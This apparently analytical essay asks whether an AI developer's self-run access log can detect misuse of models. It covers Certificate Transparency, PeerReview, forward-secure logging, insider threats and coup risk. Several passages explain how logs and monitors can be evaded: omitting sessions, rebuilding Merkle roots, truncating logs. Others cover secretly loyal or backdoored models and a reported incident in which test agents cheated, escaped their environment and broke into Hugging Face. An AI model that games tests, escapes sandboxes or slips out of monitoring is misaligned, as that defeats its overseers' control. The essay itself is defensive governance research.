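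Auditing covers only a sample. Suppose that each certificate a browser receives has a probability p of being audited, and that the attacker sends false certificates to browsers k times. The probability that every one of them escapes the audit is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With the same p, it is 95% for k = 300 and 1% for k = 1. If p = 0, it is zero no matter how many false certificates the attacker uses.

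Random audits are therefore much better at catching mass surveillance than at catching an attack on one person. The false Google certificate from DigiNotar affected roughly 300,000 IP addresses. If each address had provided one chance to audit the certificate, an audit rate of 1 in 100,000 would have had about a 95% chance of catching it. The same rate would almost never catch an attack on a single dissident.

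The formula also assumes p is the same for everyone, but p is zero for an attacker who knows the target uses Safari, which has no SCT auditing. Someone who controls the victim's internet connection could also try to block the report to Google. The proofs cover only certificates that the monitor checked.

### What gossip can and cannot show

Another proposal, gossip, is meant to detect equivocation. Browsers would pass on the signed tree heads they receive from logs, and a monitor would check that they are consistent with the version of the log it has seen. A tree head contains a hash of the whole log and does not name any website, so sharing it seems to reveal much less than sharing certificates.

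Treitz and Künnemann show that an honest monitor can use gossip to expose a dishonest log operator. Suppose the operator shows a browser a version of the log that includes a certificate, and shows the monitor a version without it. The browser forwards its tree head to the monitor, which requests a consistency proof between the two versions. The operator can't provide one, so the monitor detects the deception.

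But the monitor still doesn't have the certificate. It may be a false one that a dishonest CA issued, or an ordinary one that the operator hid to make a CA look guilty. Nobody can recover the certificate or the CA's signature from the hash in the tree head. Gossip therefore provides accountability for authenticity only when the log operators are honest, and plain CT already provides it in that case.

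Signed certificate timestamp (SCT) auditing gives the monitor both the full certificate, which it needs to hold a certificate authority responsible, and the SCT, which it needs to show that a log operator omitted an entry.

Gossip also has practical problems. Browsers have no standard way to talk to each other, and home routers and firewalls often make them hard to reach. For gossip to work as in the model, browsers would also have to request inclusion proofs from the logs, which would remove most of the privacy that made gossip attractive. In *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues complained that the few existing gossip protocols were not suitable for near-term deployment and relied on global groups of auditors whom users had to trust blindly. Browsers have not adopted gossip, and Treitz and Künnemann describe it as deprecated.

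They do suggest a simpler way to make equivocation harder, in which monitors could also request inclusion proofs for individual certificates, as a browser would. An operator can often recognise a monitor because it downloads the whole log. The extra requests would make it harder for the operator to decide which version of the log to show.

### Receipts from the monitor

SCT auditing still depends on an honest monitor. A monitor that ignores a false certificate can claim never to have received it, and nobody else can tell whether that is true. Treitz and Künnemann therefore added receipts to their model. When a browser sends a certificate to the monitor, the monitor returns a signed receipt, and the browser can refuse to continue until it gets one.

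Suppose the owner of example.org discovers that someone has been using a false certificate for her site, and that the monitor she hired never warned her. If a user's browser kept the receipt and passes it to her, she can prove that the monitor had seen the certificate. With receipts, the model provides accountability for authenticity even if the CAs, the log operators and the monitor are all dishonest. The model now relies on the domain owner, who knows which certificates she ordered and has good reason to want false ones found.

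Treitz and Künnemann stress that this is not a worked-out proposal. One difficulty is that the browser would have to send the receipt to the real example.org, but the victim of a false certificate is connected to an impostor and can't easily tell the difference. They think it would be more realistic for domain owners to pose as ordinary users from time to time and test whether the monitor responds. Several monitors could also test each other. Every user's browser would still have to demand receipts from the monitor, so that the monitor could not tell tests from real reports.

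The browser can enforce this because it can reject a certificate if the monitor won't sign a receipt. A log user who can't refuse anything would have to depend on the monitor to issue a receipt voluntarily.

### What the proofs leave out

Tamarin's proofs are symbolic, meaning they treat cryptographic operations as perfect. In the model, nobody can forge a signature without the key, and Merkle tree proofs always work as intended. Treitz and Künnemann assume these properties of Merkle trees rather than prove them. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, modelled the trees in detail with a similar program, ProVerif. They conclude that anyone can verify what the log outputs, so nobody needs to trust whoever maintains it. This seems to contradict the attack described above.

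The disagreement comes from who checks the log. In Cheval and colleagues' model, the browser checks it itself, and there is no separate monitor that could see a different version. Real browsers leave this to others, which Treitz and Künnemann's attack exploits. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for people who build such systems, also says that nobody has to trust the operator if users do all the checks. But it warns that people often forget some of the checks and still believe they have verified the log.

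The Tamarin model also assumes that all parties share one clock and that messages between a log and its readers travel over a secure channel. Without the secure channel, an attacker could replay an old reply from a log and make it look as if an honest operator had removed an entry. Real logs use encrypted connections to prevent this. The model leaves out certificate revocation. It identifies the guilty parties but does not cover their punishment, which took Google and Mozilla years to settle in the Symantec case.

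Within these limits, the results are easy to check. Treitz and Künnemann have published their files, and the automatic proofs take about five hours on an ordinary processor. A few proofs needed some manual help. The researchers also confirmed that every step in their model can occur, since a model in which nothing happens would satisfy almost any security property.

A much larger gap is that the model doesn't represent why an honest party might become dishonest. Each party is either honest or under the attacker's control, and the model includes no owners, employees, fees or governments. Two log operators count as different if they have different names, even if they share an owner, as WoSign and StartCom did.

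## What fails when one developer fills every role

In Treitz and Künnemann's model of CT, two departments of one company could count as independent parties. An AI developer that keeps its own access log has such departments, but they all report to the same managers. The table lists them alongside the parties that do the same work in CT.

| Task | In CT | With a developer's own access log |
|---|---|---|
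| Acting | A CA issues a certificate | An employee, or an AI agent working for one, uses the model with special privileges |
| Recording | Log operators, at least two per certificate | The developer's logging system |
| Holding a receipt | The website's server and every browser that connects to it | Nobody outside the developer |
| Knowing what should have happened | The domain owner | The manager who approved the access |
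| Checking | Monitors | The developer's security staff |
| Penalising | Browser vendors | The developer's management and, within limits, regulators |

The most important difference is whether an outsider has to receive evidence. A false certificate can't fool a browser without giving an outsider evidence, even if the outsider never looks at it. An engineer who runs a model with its refusals switched off reads the answer on a screen inside the company, and nobody else has to receive anything.

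The domain owner's role in Certificate Transparency is also hard to fill for an access log. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes Certificate Transparency in terms of a claim, a believer and a verifier. The certificate authority claims that it may issue a certificate for a domain, the browser believes this, and the domain owner can verify it because she knows which certificates she ordered. With an access log, the developer would claim that it authorised and recorded every privileged session. Governments, customers and the developer's board might believe this. To verify it, someone would have to know which sessions took place, and the people who know that work for the developer.

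An outsider may not know that the model exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, an outsider reading an access log would have had no independent idea of what entries to expect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse by insiders "without external oversight" among its concerns about internal deployment.

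### Merging the roles one at a time

If the roles were fully separate, the developer's staff would use the model, an outside firm would keep the log, a second firm would read it, and a regulator could fine the developer for what the log showed. If the firm keeping the log could somehow see every session, an executive who wanted to hide one would need that firm's help.

If the developer keeps the log itself, all assurance that the log is complete is lost, because the developer can leave out a session and nobody else has anything to compare with the log. When a certificate authority uses its own log, a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) from a second operator and SCT auditing make up for the lack of independence. The access log has no second operator and no browser to check it.

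Hicks makes the same point from a cryptographic perspective. If a log's hashes and signatures are sound, the remaining threat is that whoever supplies the entries will tamper with them before they are logged. An access log would also need a lot of editing to remove confidential details before events are logged, and the operator could use that step to hide other things without touching the log's cryptography.

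This first merger still leaves some protections in place. The outside monitor reads every entry that does exist and has no reason to overlook an embarrassing one. It also keeps the signed roots from earlier visits, so the developer can't change an old entry. If two outside readers compare roots, the developer can't show them different versions of the log either.

When the developer also monitors the log, an entry that records clear misuse may sit there for years if the security team's manager would rather not know about it.

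If nobody outside the developer has saved an old root, the developer can delete an entry, rebuild the Merkle tree from the remaining entries and sign the new root. All inclusion and consistency proofs for the new tree will check out. The tree then protects the log only against people who can't sign new roots or replace the saved ones. That is still useful, because an engineer who copies the weights can't quietly remove the entry afterwards, but it doesn't stop the people who run the log or anyone who can give them orders.

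Outsiders have recently begun to do some of the monitor's work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two cases in which evaluators worked inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

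The heads of both companies have since promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised it on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also want developers to give the evaluator reasons for refusing any request for information. This would be a real gain, since an evaluator can learn something even from a refusal, but she first has to know what to ask for.

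Both visits were about the conduct of AI agents, not whether a senior person had misused a model. An embedded evaluator mostly reads what the developer's own systems have recorded, so her presence undoes the second merger but not the first.

The last role to merge is that of imposing penalties. In CT, browser vendors could ruin Symantec's certificate business without Symantec's consent. Inside a developer, management decides whether to dismiss someone, tell the board or do nothing, and a chief executive under suspicion may be the one who decides. Hicks collects evidence that information achieves little unless someone can act on it. In England, local authorities had to publish datasets instead of undergoing formal audits, and the researchers who studied the change found that it had weakened accountability.

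State law keeps the developer from filling every role entirely on its own. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same text. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer whose plan doesn't commit it to logging privileged access doesn't violate the plan by failing to log it. They recommend that developers tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models, and how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters. This would give regulators more information than they have now, but they would be relying on the developer's own account.

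Losing an outside body that can impose penalties probably matters less than the two earlier mergers of roles. Even an outside regulator would have little to punish if it never saw the log, or saw one with the damaging entries missing.

### Why an omitted session leaves no evidence outside

The case against relying on a self-run log can be put as a short argument:

1. CT can trace a violation only if an honest outsider holds evidence of the event.
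2. Privileged access takes place between the developer's staff and the developer's machines.
3. So if the developer leaves a session out of its log, no outsider holds evidence of it.
4. So a log without suspicious entries does not show that nothing suspicious happened.

Research on distributed systems suggests that the premise about honest outsiders is not specific to CT, so a better protocol may not remove it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for holding computers to account in networks whose members don't trust one another, such as a file system shared between several organisations. The system can detect a very wide range of misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody thought of in advance, but the paper is explicit about its limits.

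In PeerReview, each computer (a node) keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. A node sends a signed commitment to its own log along with each message, and the commitment covers the entry for that message. The recipient returns a signed commitment to its own log with its acknowledgement. Each node then has signed evidence that the other logged the exchange. If either node later deletes the entry, its log will no longer match the commitment it signed.

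Other nodes audit each node's log. They collect the commitments the node has given out and check that all of them fit a single log. They then replay the log by feeding its recorded inputs into a clean copy of the software the node should be running and comparing the outputs with those in the log. A difference proves that the node broke the rules, and since the log is signed, any other node can check the proof for itself.

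Haeberlen and colleagues prove a guarantee with two parts. First, if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose at least one of the faulty nodes involved or suspect it permanently. Second, no correct node ever exposes another correct node. The first part may fail if a node and all its auditors are faulty.

Detection is limited to faults that occur "in a way that affects a correct node." Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this limit with a server that lends storage space to clients, who must return what they have borrowed before asking for more. If a client breaks this rule and the server detects the violation but doesn't report it, the server becomes an accomplice. A third node can see only that the server made the client a loan, which is allowed, so it can't expose the client. If the client is an executive and the server is the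 developer's machines, the third node is everyone outside the company.

*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel), defines a node as detectably faulty if the behaviour it shows to correct nodes could not have come from a node that followed the rules. By this definition, a developer that omits one session but otherwise runs its log properly is faulty but not detectably so, because an honest developer would show outsiders the same behaviour if that session had never happened.

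PeerReview argues that a fault no correct node can observe has little practical relevance, because as far as the correct nodes can tell, the faulty ones are behaving correctly. This is reasonable for a file server, where a fault that never affects anyone's files hardly matters, but it seems wrong for privileged access to a powerful model. If someone secretly trains a model to be loyal to him, outsiders can't see it at the time, and the effects later reach them through what looks like an ordinary product.

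PeerReview also has trouble with entries that are present but misleading. It can't verify that a weather station that logged a gale experienced one, because the wind is an input from outside the system. The stated purpose of a session with an AI model is also an outside input. And PeerReview checks behaviour against a written protocol, so it misses conduct that follows the rules but defeats their aim. If a developer's rules let the chief executive approve his own access, an accurate log will show an approved session.

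Haeberlen and colleagues assume that nobody has a trusted probe inside the machines being checked, and they say a detector with more sensors could do more. Their result applies to a developer's log as long as the developer controls everything that observes the machines.

### What outside copies, penalties and victims can still do

One reply to the argument is that outsiders don't need to run the log to make it useful. If the developer sends every new signed root to a few universities or rival companies, it can't change earlier entries without contradicting a root it has signed. The roots take little space to store or send. A signed commitment in PeerReview, for example, is only 156 bytes. Sharing roots would have helped at DigiNotar, where the intruder altered records after the event.

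Copies of the log that the developer cannot alter would help with an AI developer too, since misuse may look innocent when it happens. Suppose an executive's long sessions on political strategy are logged in March because nobody sees any reason to leave them out. When people start asking questions in June, the developer can no longer remove them. But the copies contain only what the developer chose to record, so they don't protect against misuse planned in advance. Somebody planning to seize power presumably knows in March that the sessions must stay hidden, and can arrange for them never to enter the log.

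Another reply is that a company that keeps a false log could be fined or lose customers, and its managers might be prosecuted. Haeberlen and colleagues list deterrence first among the benefits of accountability, and for most companies on most days the risk of a scandal is probably a better safeguard than any proof. But deterrence also depends on the chance of discovery. If a company would lose $1 billion when caught and has a one in a hundred chance of being caught, the expected cost is $10 million. An omission from a log that only the developer controls is unlikely to be discovered, for the reasons the argument gives. A fine may also fail to deter someone who expects to be running the country by the time anyone checks the log.

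The company could also call the omission a mistake. In PeerReview, a message that doesn't arrive may be late or suppressed, and the other nodes can only suspect the sender. Logging systems do break down, as Cloudflare's did in 2025, and a missing entry looks much the same whether a bug caused it or someone ordered the omission. Hicks notes that people who expect to be held to account may respond by keeping fewer records. A developer could openly decide, for respectable privacy reasons, not to log some kinds of session.

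The most damaging objection to this argument is that privileged access often doesn't stay inside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face left traces on Hugging Face's own systems, and a supplier that rents computers to a developer can see how heavily the developer uses them. In such cases an outsider holds evidence and the argument fails, though how far it fails depends on the type of misuse. The victims of a hacking campaign may notice it, but advice on how to get round a parliament has no victim who could notice at the time. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who subtly alters training data so that a back door, and loyalty to him, persist from one generation of models to the next. The people this harms might learn of it years later or never.

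The argument should therefore be limited to misuse that stays inside the developer until it is too late to stop it. That is only some misuse, but it includes the less visible ways of gaining power that worry people concerned about coups.

### A log that can incriminate its operator but hardly clear it

A self-run log can still be useful evidence, depending on what it contains. If a developer's signed log shows that the chief executive ran an unguarded model all night without approval, outsiders have good reason to believe it, because the company could have left the entry out and can't easily disown its signature. Haeberlen and colleagues use the term "signed confession" for a log that contradicts the signer's own commitments or records behaviour the rules forbid. But the absence of incriminating entries doesn't show that a developer is innocent, because a careful guilty developer's log wouldn't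 contain any either.

A log entry that records misuse can be held against the company, but not necessarily against the person it names, because whoever controls the log can write a false entry that blames a subordinate. PeerReview prevents this between nodes by requiring every entry for a received message to include the sender's signature. An access log could require each user to sign her own requests, but this protects her only if the company doesn't hold a copy of her signing key.

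Some arithmetic shows how lopsided the evidence is. The figures are illustrative, and the inference is the author's own and not a published result. Suppose that, before anyone opens the log, there is a 10% chance that somebody at the developer has misused a model. Let d be the chance that misuse, if it took place, would appear in the log. When there has been no misuse, the log is almost always clean. By Bayes' rule, the chance of misuse after a clean log is then about

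0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

If the log would record misuse nine times in ten, d is 0.9, and a clean log lowers the probability of misuse from 10% to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. If it would record misuse only one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9.1%, so a clean log is very little evidence that no misuse occurred.

We also need the chance that an entry showing misuse would appear by error when everyone is innocent. In the last column below, we put this chance at one in a thousand.

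| Chance that misuse would be logged | Chance of misuse after a clean log | Chance of misuse after an incriminating entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1.1% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 5.3% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 92% |

Even the worst of these logs is strong evidence when it shows misuse, but it seldom will, because it misses nine cases in ten. The value of a clean log depends almost entirely on d, the share of misuse that the log catches. The developer controls d and also has an interest in having outsiders believe it is high.

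Outsiders can try to measure how much the monitoring misses. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were in effect a test of how much an AI agent could do undetected. Where developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, Delaney and colleagues want them to report what share of known bad behaviour the monitor flags and how often it raises a false alarm, the two numbers the calculation needs. But such a test runs with management's consent and the logging switched on, so it can show how the log performs against an agent or an ordinary employee, but not against someone who can switch it off.

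For that reason, a single value of d for the whole company is misleading. Suppose the 10% consists of an 8% chance that an engineer with no control over the log misused the model and a 2% chance that an executive with such control did, and that they did not both do it. The log would record misuse by the engineer nine times in ten and misuse by the executive one time in ten. After a clean log, the chance for the engineer falls from 8% to 0.9%, while the chance for the executive falls only from 2% to 1.9%. The executive's share of the suspicion therefore rises from a fifth to about two thirds.

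## Which person inside the developer is the suspect

A developer has at least four possible suspects: the engineer and the executive in that calculation, the administrator who runs the logging system, and the company itself if everyone with a say agrees. The usefulness of an in-house log depends heavily on which of them is responsible.

Suppose somebody starts a model without safeguards at 1:10 a.m. and spends three hours using it to look for a way into a newspaper's email system. The company's rules forbid this.

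### An engineer with no control over the log

An in-house log works well when an engineer uses a model without approval on her own initiative. She reaches the model through an interface that other people built, which records her name, the model version and an empty approval field in an entry she can't edit. A security analyst then compares the entry with her assigned work and asks her about it, and her managers have no obvious reason to protect her.

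An insider has some advantages over an outside attacker. In *AI Integrity*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that insiders already know a company's systems and the gaps in its monitoring. They also worry about junior researchers, who work directly with training data and weights but are less visible than executives. An engineer might copy the weights to a machine the log doesn't cover, or borrow a colleague's account.

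A company's leaders want to close such gaps because a rogue engineer endangers them too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, approval by several people for sensitive changes, and stronger programmes against insider threats. Criminal law is a less certain deterrent. If no foreign government is involved, they expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no case that tests whether it covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access.

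### An administrator who turns

Suppose the log contains the engineer's session, and the next morning she bribes the administrator to remove it. If the log is an ordinary file, he can delete the line. Forward-secure logging makes the deletion detectable by using a new key for every entry and destroying the old one.

Bellare and Yee formally defined the goal in 1997 and called it forward integrity. As *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, explains, the theft of the current key should not undermine earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a practical scheme. It needs a second machine, which they call the trusted machine, that the administrator can't reach. At the start, the two machines share a secret key, A_0. Suppose the night session is entry 120. The logging machine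 then does the following:

1. It hashes the entry together with the hash from the previous step, so that Y_120 = H(Y_119, entry 120). Y_120 therefore depends on every entry so far.
2. It computes a tag, Z_120 = MAC(A_120, Y_120). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a checksum that nobody can produce without the key.
3. It writes the entry, Y_120 and Z_120 to the disk.
4. It computes the next key, A_121 = H(A_120), and erases A_120.

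The full scheme also encrypts each entry, so that an intruder can't read the old ones.

Anyone who has one key can compute all the later ones, but nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover an earlier one. If the administrator becomes dishonest when the log has reached entry 150, the only key left on the logging machine is A_151. To change entry 120, he would need new tags for entries 120 to 150, and the machine has erased the keys for all of them. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can hash A_0 120 times to get A_120, recompute the tag and detect the change.

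The administrator can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion at its next check. Schneier and Kelsey say that to prevent deletion altogether, a company needs hardware that can't erase entries, such as write-once disks or a paper printout.

He might instead cut off the end of the log, from entry 120 onwards, and blame a crash. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme ends every log with a closing entry, which he can't forge at an earlier point, so a log without one is suspicious. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) claims to fully prevent truncation with a newer system, Nitro, which encrypts the tags so an attacker can't recover the older tag that a shortened log would need.

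From entry 151 onwards, the administrator can write whatever he likes. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control. In *Interesting bit of a quote*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Travis H. (2006) quotes Kelsey's caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

The same limit applies to logs of what AI agents do. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a logging system they built for agents. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests and added about 48 microseconds per event, so a developer could hardly object that such a log would slow its work. But the researchers say they did not aim for completeness, so an event may never reach the log.

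Forward security matters most when the logging machine is often out of contact with the trusted one. Schneier and Kelsey say that if the connection is fast and always available, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted one as it writes it. Machines in a data centre usually have such a connection, so an AI developer's best defence against its administrator may be a live copy of the log on a machine he doesn't run, with forward security as a backup for when the connection fails.

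Whoever runs the trusted machine holds A_0, and can use it to compute every key and forge any entry. If the administrator's boss controls both machines, the scheme protects the log from the administrator but not from the boss. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates creating a log from verifying it by using digital signatures, which people can check without being able to produce them. A company could then let several teams and the board's auditors check the log without enabling any of them to forge it.

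### Leaders who decide beforehand

If the suspect is the chief executive, he doesn't need to tamper with the log, because he can order staff to leave his sessions out of it. Suppose that on Monday he tells the head of infrastructure to exclude a confidential project. When he starts a session on that project at ten past one on Tuesday, the system doesn't record it. Entry 120, which would have recorded his session, instead records someone's routine test at two o'clock. All the tags are correct and the machine has erased every key on time, so the check on the trusted machine finds nothing wrong.

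The administrator took control after entry 150, so forward security protected the first 150 entries from him. It had no entries to protect in the chief executive's case, because he had control before the session began and left it out of the log. A chief executive who has a session logged and regrets it a week later is in much the same position as the bribed administrator, provided he can't get A_0. An administrator who plans his own night session can leave it out as the chief executive did, but he has to hide the change to the logging system from his superiors, whereas the chief executive can order it.

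Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies are worse at restraining executives than other insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that follows. The chief executive in the example might describe his session as a secret security test for a customer, and he may have appointed the person who investigates any complaint about it.

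The precedents cited are Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud. They show that people at the top of large companies do sometimes deceive everyone else. But all three came to light, so we can't infer from them how often such concealment succeeds.

A leader may not have to invent an excuse. He could cite privacy or the legal risk that Forethought notes, since a court can demand the logs as evidence.

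### Dividing duties inside the company

Companies have long dealt with untrustworthy insiders by separating duties, so that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure would work against the night session. It is not based on test results.

| Measure | Against an engineer | Against the log's administrator | Against senior leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
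| Forward-secure log | Strong | Strong for entries made before he turns | Weak |
| Two-person approval | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Security team outside research | Strong | Strong if he is not on it | Weak |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Partial | Partial | Depends on the board |
| Staff who can report outside | Rarely needed | Useful | Often the best available |

With two-person approval, the model without safeguards won't start until two other people agree. Suppose each of them would approve an improper request one time in ten. If they decide independently, both will approve it one time in a hundred. But if both owe their jobs to the person asking, the second approval adds little, and the chance that both approve could be far higher than one in ten. Forethought also mentions the risk that two people will conspire, one writing malicious code and the other approving it.

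Forethought would prefer that developers not train unguarded models at all, or train one only for a particular test and delete it afterwards. An insider who wanted to use one would then have to create it first, and somebody might notice.

A security team outside the research hierarchy can pursue an alert even when the head of research is in a hurry to release something. The team should be able to read the log but not change it, and researchers should not see the rules that trigger its alerts. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, makes a similar point about testing in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The staff best placed to give a model a secret loyalty are those who shape its behaviour late in training. If they can read the code of the team that tests for hidden goals, they can teach the model to pass its tests without that team's help. Davidson therefore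 wants the teams kept apart.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting up the work of filtering training data in the same way, but they warn that this slows people down and concentrates power in the few who know the whole process. However the company divides its teams, they usually all answer to the chief executive.

Internal audit is meant to avoid this problem by reporting to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, say it could examine access controls, logging, monitoring and the controls on who may override a safeguard. The chief auditor proposes a plan of work and the board approves it.

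An auditor could start a session herself and check whether the log recorded it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for data filters, in which a company plants samples it knows are malicious and checks that the filters catch them. The auditor's test would reveal a broken log, but it would miss one that excluded only the chief executive's account. To find that exclusion, she would have to read the logging system's settings and ask who had changed them and why.

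An auditor would also have to come often enough, since DigiNotar's intruder came and went between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues consider schedules from yearly to continuous, and cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen once for every three or so new models.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already asked to give a board or similar body responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, but they can decide how to organise the work. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers yet covers governance and organisational controls. They also cite work by Schuett on how hard it is to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the founder effectively chooses the directors, reporting to the board is much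 like reporting to him. An outside firm hired to do the internal audit would still be reading a log that the company had written.

Recent proposals take the possibility of a corrupt chief executive seriously. Forethought, the most direct, says security must hold against even the most senior insiders. It wants different human teams to control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a threat, but a chief executive who can override security controls could suspend many of the technical measures they recommend. Gomez and colleagues address the problem through the auditors' reporting line and controls on overrides, which can restrain a chief executive if the board is willing to act on what it learns.

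### How many people have to keep the secret

A common reason for optimism is that large companies are bad at keeping secrets. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how a company building a secretly loyal model could be caught. Its own employees might test the model in unexpected ways, or look through training data records that the plotters failed to delete. If the company has stored the weights, someone might discover the loyalty five years later with a better test. He thinks that, until quite late in the development of very advanced AI, such a company might conclude it would probably be caught.

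A simple formula shows why numbers matter. If n people know a secret and each independently has a probability r of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is

(1 − r)^n.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, a secret known to 50 people has about an 8% chance of surviving, while one known to three people has an 86% chance. The 5% is invented, and the formula probably underestimates the chance that a secret survives, because a leader will choose accomplices who are unlikely to talk, and people who see their colleagues stay silent often do the same.

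Secretly training a new model over several months might well involve 50 people. The night session involves perhaps three: the chief executive, the head of infrastructure who exempted his account, and an analyst who wondered why so many chips were busy. The argument that too many people would have to be involved is therefore much stronger against a long project than against one night's misuse, although a leader who repeats the misuse every night gives more people a chance to notice.

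AI agents could reduce the number of people needed for even the long project. Forethought warns that an executive could have AI systems train secretly loyal successors without any other human knowing. AI already does some of the technical work. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. Colleagues can still read that code and ask what it is for, so his report isn't evidence that fewer people know its purpose. But if agents also approve access, maintain the log and read the alerts, one person could carry out the night session alone.

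AI agents might also report misuse, and Forethought suggests configuring them to alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. But the developer's leaders control the agents' training and instructions. They can also switch off an agent that objects, whereas an employee who resigns still remembers what she saw.

On balance, employees are a real check on large conspiracies today but a weak one on a single session, and they will become a weaker check if companies automate the jobs where people could notice something wrong. For an access log, the jobs that matter most are approving the use of unguarded models, changing the logging settings and reading the alerts. Keeping people in these three would cost much less than keeping them in every job that AI could do.

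Those people also need someone to report to. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, as a backup for when other kinds of transparency fail. The head of infrastructure who receives Monday's order may find that everyone she could complain to inside the company works for the chief executive who gave it. The log helps her a little, because without it he would not have had to ask anyone for an exemption. If the system records changes to its own settings, she also has evidence besides her word.

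### When the whole company agrees

Suppose, finally, that the chief executive, the security team, the auditors and the board all want somebody to break into the newspaper's email. The published rules still forbid it, but nobody inside the developer will enforce them. A shared commercial interest or a government order might produce this kind of agreement.

Separating duties no longer helps, because the people with different duties all want the same thing. Forward security doesn't help either, since the company holds A_0 and can recompute every tag in a rewritten log.

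The company may still keep an accurate log, perhaps to manage the project or to make sure nobody uses the model for anything else. If a director later falls out with the others, or new owners take over, that log could become evidence against the people who kept it. They can avoid this by never recording the session, or by rewriting the log while they still agree.

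## Investigators who depend on the suspect's records

When a whole company agrees to hide something, the usual suggestion is to send in an independent investigator. She can be scrupulously honest and still miss a hidden session if she has only the company's records to work from. The company may also have picked her, limited what she can ask and edited what she writes. Six questions help to judge how independent an investigator is:

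1. Who appoints her? A suspect will tend to pick someone who hopes to be invited back.
2. Who pays her?
3. Who sets the scope? An inquiry into June will not find a session that took place in July.
4. Who selects the records she sees?
5. Who may redact her report?
6. Who decides whether and when to publish it?

When the evidence is an access log, control over the records matters most.

### Six days at OpenAI

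The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives mixed answers to these questions. OpenAI had been running two models, with their usual safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit particular flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found a way to message one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

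Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked for the analysis. The company first invited the investigators from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August, because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, which is METR's standard policy, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before the report came out, so it does not need any one developer's money, but it does need developers to give it access. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though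 they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure will exist wherever the company under investigation chooses who investigates next time.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered, among other things, which models took part, what they did in what order, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

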